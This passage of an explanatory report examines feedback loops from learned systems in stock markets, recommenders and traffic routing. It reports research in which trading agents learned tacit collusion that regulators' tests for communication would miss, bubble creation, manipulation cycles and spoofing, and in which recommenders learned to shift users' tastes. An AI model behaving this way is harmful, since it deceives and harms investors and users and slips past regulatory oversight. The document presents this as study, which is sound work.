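Ross and colleagues' market has one stock, so if all the agents decide that it is overpriced, they sell it and the price falls. Kohli's market has 20, and a manager that dislikes one stock usually buys another. When many managers hold the same opinion, some stocks rise and others fall, but the market as a whole moves much less. Giving the managers stronger opinions increased these relative price moves from 3.3% to 4.5%, while extreme market-wide selling stayed about the same. Crowding of this kind can still be harmful, as it was for quant funds in August 2007.

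Kohli's result also depends on how much freedom the managers have. They use their opinions to adjust a portfolio around a fixed proportion of shares, so they rarely lead a client to sell everything. If language models advised millions of clients to leave the stock market, their shared opinions would matter much more.

The two simulations agree about false information that reaches every model. In Kohli's market, five days of mistaken pessimism lowered prices by about 1.2% when it affected all providers, however many there were. When it affected only one, prices fell by about 1.1% if that provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.2% if it served 10%. Using several providers therefore protects well against a fault in one of them, but poorly against false information that reaches them all or a rule that they all follow.

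### AI agents with real money

Nobody can yet test these predictions on real markets because, as Kohli notes, records of trading by AI wealth managers don't exist at scale. St. Clair (2026) reported in November, in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that human traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships.

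AI advice is much more common than AI that places orders. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors that Kohli cites, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Advice can also lead many people to make the same trade, but each investor can still ignore it or wait.

The best-known public trial is Alpha Arena, which the AI laboratory Nof1 runs with its own money. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the first season was meant to test whether a language model could trade systematically with little guidance. For 17 days in October and November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 in cryptocurrency contracts, borrowing up to 20 times their own money. They all received the same market data and instructions, and no news.

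Qwen3-Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 about 5%. The other four models lost heavily, though reports differ on how much. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports a 31% loss for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the final balance in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* implies a loss of 42%.

Nof1 put $320,000 into the next round, which added American shares, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*. Eight models each traded under four sets of rules. Sina reported that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the accounts together lost about a third of their money. Qwen made 43 trades in the first season and 1,418 in one of the new tests. Nof1 found that small changes in the wording of a prompt could greatly change how often a model traded and whether it bet on rises or falls.

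These trials show that language models can lose real money quickly, and that trading costs add up when they trade too often. The trials don't reliably show which model trades best, because each round lasted only a few weeks and every model faced the same run of prices. Sina's figures for 11 similar contests give a better idea of typical performance, and the median model made money in only two of them.

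Alpha Arena can't show whether AI traders destabilise markets. The six accounts in the first season held $60,000 in total and could control at most $1.2 million of contracts, too little to have much effect on the price of a major cryptocurrency. Alpha Arena also hasn't established whether the models follow trends or, if they do, whether this comes from the model or the prompt.

For the second round, Nof1 published the prompts, the models' written reasoning and their orders. Researchers could use these records to estimate g, the strength of a single agent's response to a trend, under real trading conditions by comparing each order with recent price changes. Nof1 also plans longer trials that include a simple momentum strategy for comparison, but the next season had not started by late November 2026.

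## AI traders that create trends for others to follow

The simplest Q-learner buys because the price has already risen. A trader with enough money can instead start a price rise, wait for trend-followers to join in, and sell to them. Economists worked out when this is profitable long before anyone trained an AI system to trade.

### The argument that speculators calm prices

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that profitable speculation should make prices steadier. To make money, a speculator has to buy when prices are low, which raises them, and sell when prices are high, which lowers them. Speculators who destabilise prices should lose money and eventually have to stop. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1987) quoted this argument at the start of a paper on markets with irrational traders. If it were always true, there would be little reason to worry about trained AI traders, because training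 keeps the policies that earn money, and those policies would steady prices.

But the argument assumes that speculators' trades don't change what other people want to buy. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) dropped this assumption in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* by adding trend-followers to the market.

In a simplified version of their model, with made-up numbers, a share is worth £100, and good news will raise its value to £110. Speculators hear the news in period 1 and everyone else hears it in period 2. In period 3 the company is wound up and pays £110 a share. Value investors hold 1,000 fewer shares for every £1 the price is above what they think the share is worth. In period 2, trend-followers hold 500 shares for every £1 the price rose in period 1. Since 1,000 shares move the price by £1, the trend-followers' loop gain, G, is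 0.5.

If speculators buy X thousand shares in period 1 and sell them all in period 2, the prices are

period 1: £100 + X

period 2: £110 + G × X

and the speculators' profit, in thousands of pounds, is

X × [10 − (1 − G)X]

The table shows what happens when each speculator chooses the most profitable amount.

| Market | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Speculators' total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
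| No speculators | £100 | £110 | £110 | – |
| One speculator, no trend-followers | £105 | £110 | £110 | £25,000 |
| One speculator and trend-followers | £110 | £115 | £110 | £50,000 |
| Two rival speculators and trend-followers | £113.33 | £116.67 | £110 | £44,444 |
| Very many rivals and trend-followers | £120 | £120 | £110 | £0 |

Without trend-followers, Friedman's argument holds. The speculator turns one jump of £10 into two steps of £5. With trend-followers, the same speculator buys twice as many shares, because a higher price in period 1 brings in more buyers in period 2. The speculator still buys low and sells high, but the price rises £5 above the shares' value, and the trend-followers lose £25,000.

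Competition makes the overshoot worse because rival speculators together buy more than one would, even though competition removes the profit on their early purchases. The last row corresponds to the simplest case in the 1990 paper, in which many speculators know the news for certain. In the paper, they also sell short at the top, so they still make a profit. This is how De Long and colleagues reached their surprising conclusion that adding rational speculators can make prices more volatile. They cited George Soros's account of the 1960s boom in conglomerates, in which investors who understood the boom did better by buying ahead of the crowd than by betting against it.

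### One more round of trading

The result depends on how long trading lasts. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* adds trading dates and a second piece of news to the 1990 model to show when speculators destabilise or steady prices.

In the example, suppose there is one more trading period before the company pays out, and trend-followers respond only to the latest price change. Very many speculators with plenty of money would now remove the overshoot. They know every price in advance, so they would buy in periods when the price was going to be lower and sell in periods when it was going to be higher, until the difference disappeared. If the price doesn't change between periods 1 and 2, trend-followers hold nothing in period 3, and the price then is £110. It must therefore be £110 throughout. To keep it there in period 2, the speculators have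 to sell everything they bought and also sell short 5,000 shares to the trend-followers.

A single speculator would do something quite different.

| Speculators | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very many, with plenty of money | £110 | £110 | £110 | £110 |
| One | £112.50 | £125 | £117.50 | £110 |

The single speculator buys 12,500 shares in period 1, sells 3,750 at the peak and 7,500 in period 3, and keeps the last 1,250 for the payout. Selling slowly keeps the price up for the shares it has yet to sell. Its profit is £81,250. The price rises by £25 and then falls by £15, whereas without speculators or trend-followers it would have risen by £10 and stayed there.

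### Why it is hard to do this together

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, study a market between these two extremes. It has trend-followers, a few large speculators with private information, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited funds. The speculators would earn most by coordinating their trades, but each is tempted to cheat the others.

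If two speculators share the plan in the last table equally and both follow it, each makes £40,625. But in period 2 the plan requires each to keep 4,375 shares just before the price falls. If one sells everything then, the price peaks at only £120.63, but the early seller makes £50,781 and the other makes £21,875. Both speculators liked the plan at the start, but each wants to abandon it once the bubble has formed, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

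Dou and colleagues identify another obstacle at the start of the plan. If one speculator doesn't help push the price up and no large bubble forms, the others have no good way to punish it.

Human traders would normally need to talk to one another to overcome such problems, and regulators look for evidence of such communication. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), the same three economists had already found that Q-learners can manage without talking. The speculators in that simpler setting have private information about a share but no trend-followers to exploit. They would earn most as a group by trading cautiously, because large orders quickly move the price and use up the profit. But each would gain in the short run by trading more.

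In some of the simulations, the Q-learners learned to trade less aggressively. When the price moved past a certain threshold, they all traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits. After enough of these episodes, an agent gives large orders a lower score. The agents can coordinate this way without communicating, because each can infer from the price whether another has placed overly large orders.

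This works only if random trading doesn't hide what the speculators are doing. Dou and colleagues found that it also requires many investors whose trades don't depend on information. When random trading is heavy, profits are also high, but for a different reason. A large order sometimes loses money through bad luck, so the learner lowers its score for large orders and rarely places one again. If all the learners do this, they earn as much as if they had agreed to keep their orders small. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of random trading, neither mechanism produced collusion.

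### What planning adds

Those learners used what Goldstein calls reactive Q-learning, which adjusts its scores in response to past outcomes. The learners in the later paper also have planning modules, which let them anticipate how a trade today will change later prices and profits.

In the example, the single speculator pays £112.50 in period 1 for shares that will pay out £110. This makes sense only because of what the trend-followers will do next. A reactive learner could find the strategy in principle, since Q-learning passes later rewards back to the actions that led to them. But it would have to buy, wait and sell at the right times by chance, and do so often enough for the scores to change. A planner that can predict how the trend-followers will respond doesn't have to wait for luck. (Gemini-3-Flash did part of this when it forecast prices by predicting the other forecasters.)

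The planning speculators in Dou and colleagues' simulations learned to coordinate without communicating. When the share's value rose, they bought together until the price exceeded that value, then sold together until the price came back. They could also push the price below the share's value before buying back. They sustained this plan with a more complicated version of the price triggers in the collusion study. Goldstein reports that neither reactive Q-learners nor speculators who compete normally behave like this, and that prices became more volatile and more prone to sudden reversals.

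This happened when trend-following was strong, as the simple example would suggest. In the version with three periods and one speculator, news worth £10 takes the price above value by

£5 × G / (1 − G)

The overshoot is about 56p when the gain, G, is 0.1, £5 when it is 0.5 and £20 when it is 0.8. At 0.32, the gain that Kurth and colleagues fitted for US shares, the overshoot would be about £2.35. This estimate is rough because the speculator in the example faces no competition or trading costs and has no doubts about the news.

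### Whether rivals or better-funded arbitrageurs would stop it

One speculator can create a trend for others to follow if it is large enough to move the price. Extra speculators make this strategy harder to coordinate, but they don't necessarily make the market safer. In the three-period version, they raise the peak price. In the version with an extra round of trading, a very large number of them removes the overshoot completely, but only because they can all sell short without limit. New speculators who have little money, or who look only one step ahead, may join the buying.

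More money behind the value investors helps more dependably. If they respond twice as strongly to mispricing, the same trend-following orders move the price half as far, and G drops from 0.5 to 0.25. With one speculator, the overshoot falls from £5 to £1.67.

However, betting against a bubble that somebody is still inflating is expensive. An arbitrageur who sells short at £112.50 in the longer example will eventually gain £2.50 a share, but must first bear a loss of £12.50 a share when the price reaches £125. If a lender then demands more money and the arbitrageur can't provide it, the arbitrageur has to buy the shares back, which pushes the price up further. This is why the limit on the arbitrageurs' funds matters so much in Dou and colleagues' market.

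The similarity of the AI systems may also matter. In Wharton's interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, the researchers list similar algorithms and a concentrated supply of AI technology among the conditions that increase the scope for collusion. If they are right, many firms using one supplier's model could behave like a market with far fewer traders. The evidence for these conditions comes from the collusion study, not the one on planning.

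### Why a test for trend-following would miss it

An experimenter who measured how the single speculator responds to price changes would wrongly conclude that it makes the market more stable. The speculator buys before the price has moved and sells after each of the two rises, so on that measure it looks like a contrarian, with a negative g.

The loop gain comes entirely from the trend-followers, and at 0.5 it is well below the threshold for instability. The speculator creates the disturbance, choosing its size and timing to profit as much as possible from the trend-followers' reaction. To detect this, an experimenter would have to put the agent in a market with trend-followers, compare prices with and without the agent, and check whether its profits come from the trend-followers' losses.

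A speculator who creates a trend for others to follow amplifies price movements if the price returns to value afterwards, but destabilises the market if they keep starting new cycles. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to keep starting new cycles in a simulated market. It bought for about 26 days, pushed the price by buying and selling at the same time for 38, sold gradually for 130, and waited about 28 days before starting again. In each of 20 test runs of 2,000 days, it completed 8 to 11 cycles and made a profit, with an average return of 37.7%. The cycles became regular and did not die out.

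Those cycles depend on how orders move the price. If impact is permanent and proportional to the size of an order, a trader can't profit by buying and selling the same number of shares, because the sale reverses the price rise caused by the purchase. But if impact grows with the square root of order size, an order for one lot of shares might move the price by £1 and an order for 9 lots by only £3. A trader who buys 9 lots one at a time then pushes the price up by £9, and can sell them all in one order that lowers it by £3. The average sale price is higher than the average purchase price, so the trader makes money even with no trend-followers in the market. Real impact fades over time, which makes this harder, but Kohli used the same square-root rule to simulate AI wealth managers.

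*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) found that a learner can discover profitable round trips without knowing the formula for price impact. Learners can also mislead other traders without buying to move the price. According to *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Byrd showed in 2022 that a trading agent can discover that its most profitable policy is spoofing, which means placing orders to create a false impression of demand. The agent needed only a reward for profit and other traders who watched the order book, and nobody had told it to deceive them.

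### From simulated speculators to real ones

Goldstein argues that simulations like these predict real behaviour better than experiments on people do. People may act differently in a laboratory than in a real market, but an algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two. This argument is reasonable for simple Q-learners but less convincing for language models, some of which recognised the 2008 forecasting experiment from its instructions.

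The larger difficulty is that a real market differs from the simulated one, even if the algorithm is the same. The simulated speculators learn alongside the same few rivals in a market whose rules stay fixed. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed the collusion paper at a workshop, noted that its results describe how the algorithms behave once learning has stabilised. If learning took a million rounds to stabilise, at one round per trading day, that would be about 4,000 years. A firm could train its agent much faster in a simulator, but the agent would have learned to coordinate with simulated rivals, and another firm's agent might react differently to the same price.

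An agent that plans should need less experience, and it can exploit trend-followers without coordinating with anybody. A single large speculator is therefore a more plausible near-term danger than a group that has to coordinate. Its opportunities depend on how predictable the trend-followers are. Real trend-followers vary their rules and may stop trading after repeated losses, and investors who recognise the pattern can sell before the speculator does.

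Exchanges already use some reinforcement learning. In the 2024 version of their collusion paper, Dou and colleagues note that US regulators had approved a Nasdaq order type based on it. But that system adjusts how long an order waits before it can trade, which is very different from planning a bubble. Nobody has shown that a deployed AI trader has done what the simulated speculators did, and market data alone may not reveal it because outsiders can't tell which firms use which algorithms.

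Existing law may also be poorly suited to this behaviour. Goldstein notes that regulators have traditionally required evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion, and the simulated speculators had neither. He suggests the rules may have to change for algorithms. A rule based on outcomes could catch honest traders, since a rise followed by a fall can also happen when they overestimate good news.

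### The Bank of England's view of the risk

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system, gave a speech on how AI trading models could threaten stability (Hall (2024), *Monsters in the deep?*). Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported his warnings that such agents might collude in ways that escape detection or amplify external shocks, and that firms would hold their heads of trading responsible.

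The committee discussed the subject in April 2025 in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). Much of its concern was that firms using similar models might take similar positions and all sell in a crisis. But it also considered whether an autonomous model might learn that it makes more money during market stress and take actions that make stress more likely. This is close to what Dou and colleagues' speculators do, though the Bank presented it as a possibility, not something it had observed.

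Since then the Bank has put more effort into studying herding. In October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. A parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, disagreed and wrote that it was running scenario analyses and simulations. These would focus on herding by AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

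In June 2026 the Bank of England joined the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank in *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), which puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The project will compare the models with agents that follow written rules, look for what causes similar behaviour, and examine whether that behaviour amplifies stress. Breeden discussed the dangers in a speech at the end of that month, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), her main worry was that many agents would respond to the same signal in the same way at once.

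Project Logos could test whether AI traders would deliberately start trends for others to follow, even if Dou and colleagues' simulations don't show this behaviour. The test would need a simulated market with trend-followers to exploit, and at least one agent with enough money to move the price and enough time to profit from it. If every agent were too small to affect the price, the experiment could show whether they herd, but not whether they would start a trend on purpose.

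In November 2026, Hall returned to the subject, saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The Financial Policy Committee found that month that important parts of the financial system still made only limited use of AI agents. In an October survey of financial firms, 80% of those that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These figures cover all uses of agents, so the share of firms that let them trade freely may be below 2%.

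The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It also recognises that agents could cause harm even if each one does what its owner intends. A firm that checks only whether its trading agent makes money within its risk limits would find nothing wrong with the speculator in the example.

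## Recommendation and route guidance: learned systems that change what they predict

The planning speculators profit by moving prices that other traders then follow. Outside markets, a learned system can change what it predicts without anyone intending it. When a streaming service recommends a film, more people watch it, which can lead the service to recommend it more. A road that a navigation app shows as clear fills with the app's users, who slow traffic, and the app may then send drivers elsewhere.

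### When retraining settles down

Suppose a bank's model predicts how likely borrowers are to default, and the bank charges riskier borrowers more interest. The higher payments push some of them into default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to explain performative predictions, their term for predictions that influence the outcome. When the bank retrains its model, the new data reflect the old model's effects on borrowers.

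In a made-up example, 10% of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. A model trained on older loans predicts 10%. Once the bank uses it, 15% default, so the retrained model predicts 15%. Then 17.5% default, and with each retraining the prediction moves closer to 20%. If the model predicts 20%, then 20% default, and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

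They prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

The three terms describe the data and the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The size of a shift is the average distance that data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.
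- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data. The slope tells the learner how to adjust.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. With a large γ, error rises steeply away from the best parameters, so a small shift in the data doesn't move them far.

Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If the bank's model minimises squared error, β and γ are both 2 and cancel out, leaving a factor of ε = 0.5. The gap between the prediction and 20% does halve each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5.

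In the bank example, εβ/γ is the loop gain, and defaults settle at 10%/(1 − 0.5), which applies Wang's multiplier for a market without value traders. In general, εβ/γ is only an upper limit on the strength of the feedback and doesn't show its direction. A system can therefore settle even when εβ/γ is above 1, whereas in the small model a G above 1 always makes the market unstable. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the condition can't be relaxed, because at any value of 1 or more, retraining never settles in some cases.

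In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least a half, and 1 if it predicts less. Something similar could happen to an app that forecasts traffic jams. If it predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear. The retrained model then predicts a clear road, everyone drives there, and the forecasts keep alternating for ever. A learner that overreacts can also cause this. If the loss has no curvature, the best parameters always lie at one extreme or the other, and retraining can swing between them however weakly the predictions affect the data.

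When the condition fails, a stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with Perdomo and colleagues' paper, describes extensions to several learners that retrain at the same time. These learners also settle if the loss meets suitable conditions.

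### From clicks to exposure and back

A recommender usually learns from a log of what people clicked and uses what it has learned to decide what to show. People can click only on what they see, and their clicks go into the log for the next round of training. An item that gets some early clicks by chance can therefore be shown more, which brings it more clicks and then more exposure.

Whether the lead grows depends on how strongly exposure responds to clicks. As an illustration, take two songs, A and B, and suppose that the recommender sets the odds of showing A rather than B by

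next odds = (r × current odds)^p

Here r is how many times more likely listeners are to click on A than on B when they see it, and p is how strongly the recommender favours the song with more clicks. Suppose the songs are equally appealing (r = 1) and A happens to get 52% of the showings. With p = 2, its share rises to 54%, 58%, 65%, 78% and 93% in successive rounds. With p = 1 it stays at 52%, and with p = 0.5 it drifts back to 50%. So p acts as the loop gain, and the threshold is again 1.

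Below the threshold, the loop still amplifies real differences. If listeners are 10% more likely to click on A, A's share settles at 52% when p = 0.5 and at 70% when p = 0.9.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) studied how popularity leads to more popularity among people, with no learned system involved. The researchers offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, who could listen to, rate and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, each with its own download counts starting at zero, so that they could compare eight separate histories of the same market. They ran the whole experiment twice.

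In every world, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. The same song's success also varied more from world to world than chance would explain. Salganik and colleagues found that the songs the independent group liked best rarely did badly and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

In the first experiment, songs appeared in a random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw them ranked by downloads, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. The ranking made it clearer what others liked, but it also put popular songs where people would see them first, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A recommender directly controls which items people see first.

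Inequality was fairly stable by the end of each run, and no song took the whole market. A follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, showed 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The market as a whole did not come to match the inverted ranking, so listeners' own tastes evidently still had some influence.

A share price is pulled back towards its value more strongly than a song's popularity is, because investors can profit by buying underpriced shares. Nobody profits from correcting the download count of an overrated song, and outside an experiment there is often no independent measure of what the count should be. This is like the small model with no value traders (K = 0), where a shock moves the price to a new level and it stays there.

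Song downloads also differ from shares because they can't be resold. Trend-followers eventually sell the shares they bought, and many could sell at once. People may tire of a popular song, but its past downloads don't create a similar group of future sellers. Popularity loops are therefore more likely to preserve early luck than to end in a crash.

### Whether learned recommenders concentrate attention

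Netflix ran one of the largest tests of this on 8.56 million subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compares how concentrated viewing was in the two groups, using an index that sums the squares of each title's share of plays. The index is 0.5 if two titles each get half of the plays, and 0.82 if they split them 90 to 10.

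The improved recommender lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, almost all of it to other titles in the more popular half of the catalogue. Total viewing rose by 0.37%, and the average title suited viewers about as well as before.

Aridor and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much data titles generate. A recommender that has little data on a title tends to recommend popular ones instead. Better algorithms need less data to find a title's audience. This helps moderately popular titles most, because niche titles still have too few viewers to learn from.

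All the researchers worked at Netflix, and they compared a newer recommender with an older one, not with no recommender. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the loop develops over years, because most members were outside the test and their viewing still determined which titles were popular for both groups.

Earlier studies disagree about whether recommendations concentrate demand. Aridor and colleagues cite an experiment at the music service Spotify in which personalised recommendations spread listening more widely than unpersonalised ones, and other studies in which older algorithms concentrated demand on popular products. The choice of algorithm may explain some of the disagreement. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated 24 rounds of purchases with two algorithms. ItemKNN increased sales of mid-ranked and niche items, while SpectralCF concentrated demand almost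 entirely on the most popular ones.

With SpectralCF, each user's purchases became more evenly spread across the items they bought, even though users as a group converged on the same items. Someone who looked only at individual users could conclude that the recommender was increasing variety.

### When changing the users raises the score

A model can also reduce its errors by making people easier to predict. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.3 points. Retraining settles at a forecast of about 64%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. But a forecast of 75% has the lowest average error, even though heads then comes up only 67.5% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

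Ordinary retraining doesn't find this solution, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates which kinds of training do. It calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would act on it given enough training.

In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 0.5 now and raises its payoff in the next round by 1.

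| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Agent cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the researchers trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating stands for something like changing a user's tastes today to make tomorrow's clicks easier to predict.

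With ordinary training, the agents defected as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher, so they were copied more, and large populations often ended up cooperating even though the reward had not changed.

Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs, an agent that gave no weight to future rewards cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received a reward of 0 when it cooperated and −0.5 when it defected. Like the simplest Q-learning trader, it couldn't observe its state, and it credited its current action with the effects of an earlier one.

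The researchers also simulated a news service. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at low accuracy and more only once accuracy passed 60%, so a test of a weak recommender could miss the problem.

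As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from changing an environment went to the next learner placed there. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

The researchers built the drift in users' interests into the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how easily real people's tastes change. It does show that changing the training method can make a recommender exploit whatever influence it has, even if the reward stays the same. Real services have some reason to optimise for more than the next click. Netflix, for example, trains its recommender on signals that stand in for long-term membership. That encourages the recommender to serve members well, but could also encourage it to shape their habits.

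### Two equal roads

Crowding makes a road less attractive, so a route recommendation becomes less useful as more drivers follow it, much as a shared forecast undermines itself in laboratory markets with negative feedback. This spreads drivers out if they respond gently enough.

Suppose two equally good roads, A and B, connect the same two towns, and a share s of drivers takes A. After each trip, drivers (or the app that advises them) shift towards whichever road was faster:

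new log-odds of A = old log-odds of A − h(2s − 1)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s), which is zero when the split is even. The term 2s − 1 is A's share minus B's, and h measures how strongly choices respond to the difference. The table shows the share of drivers on road A, starting from 55%.

| Round | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 53% | 48% | 40% |
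| 2 | 51% | 51% | 69% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% | 19% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 7% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 93% |

To find the threshold, let d be the gap between A's share and a half. When d is small, the log-odds are about 4d, and the rule subtracts 2hd from them. The gap therefore follows

new gap = (1 − h/2) × old gap

and it shrinks only if h is between 0 and 4. With h at 6 the factor is −2, so each correction overshoots by twice the previous gap. The growth stops when nearly everyone is on the same road, and drivers then switch back and forth between a 93–7 split and a 7–93 one. If travel time is proportional to traffic, the average trip takes about 74% longer than with an even split.

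Drivers in this example leave the road that was crowded, as a value trader sells an overpriced share. None of them follows a trend, and they cause instability only because they all respond too strongly. The small model has the same instability when it has no trend-followers. It is then stable only if the value traders' pull, K, is below 2, and h/2 in the driving example corresponds to K.

Trend-followers raise that limit to 2 + 2G, so they could even make traffic steadier. If the rule also shifted drivers towards whichever road had just gained share, with a G of 0.6, the limit on h would rise from 4 to 6.4, and small gaps would die out at h = 6.

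### Proofs of cycles and chaos

Game theorists call a situation like this a congestion game, because how good each option is depends on how many people choose it. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* that even two learners choosing between two roads can fail to settle. Their first example is the rule above with h = 5. If both learners start with the same probability of taking road A, then for almost any starting value that probability ends up alternating between about 14% and 86%.

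In the second example, each car slows one road 40% more than it slows the other, and the drivers react even more strongly. Their choices become chaotic. From many starting points, the choices never settle into a repeating cycle, and paths that come close together later move apart again.

These drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard method that reduces the probability of each option according to its cost. With a learning rate a and a cost C, this version multiplies the probability by (1 − a)^C and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A similar version multiplies by 1 − aC, and Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that it converges in every congestion game. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a cost of 0.5, the two factors are almost identical, at 0.949 and 0.950. At the learning rate in their first example, where 1 − a is 0.000045, the factors are 0.007 and 0.5. So the choice of version,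 which hardly matters at low learning rates, can determine whether traffic settles when the rate is high.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analysed the same kind of learning in a large population. They proved that when the roads are equal, drivers always reach an even split if h is 4 or less, and almost always end up in a two-step cycle if it is higher. In their model, h is proportional to the total traffic, since each extra car adds to the delay. Even cautious learners therefore become unstable once there are enough of them. Something similar happens in a market when the number of trend-followers grows but liquidity does not.

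If the roads differ, heavy enough traffic leads to chaos. Yet each road's long-run average share of traffic is exactly what it would be if traffic had settled. Monthly traffic counts alone would therefore not reveal that drivers were spending much longer on the road than they needed to.

### What navigation apps do to real traffic

Real drivers don't all reconsider their routes at once, which helps stabilise traffic. If a random half of them do so each round, the gap is multiplied by 1 − h/4 instead of 1 − h/2, and the even split becomes stable at h = 6. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, found something similar in a more detailed model, illustrated with highway sensor data. When most drivers use live routing, they can keep switching between highways in search of a faster trip, but controlling how quickly they react to congestion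 stabilises the traffic.

The app's designers could also change what they tell drivers. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2026) identified a class of traffic information that guarantees a single stable traffic pattern and keeps traffic flowing freely.

Self-driving cars may make the problem harder, since each could learn its own route while the others are learning theirs. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated such cars alongside human drivers. Even in trivial cases, standard learning methods often failed to find the best solution or took a long time to train. Psarou and colleagues warn that training in real cities could disrupt traffic, because human drivers would keep adapting to the cars. They add that no model of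 human drivers is accurate enough to rely on simulation alone.

The evidence that navigation apps crowd drivers together is better than the evidence that they cause oscillations. In 2017, apps sent so many drivers around a congested highway and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents couldn't get out of their driveways. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues studied this kind of crowding in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) by feeding routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom into simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They ran the simulations with different shares of drivers following the app, from none to all.

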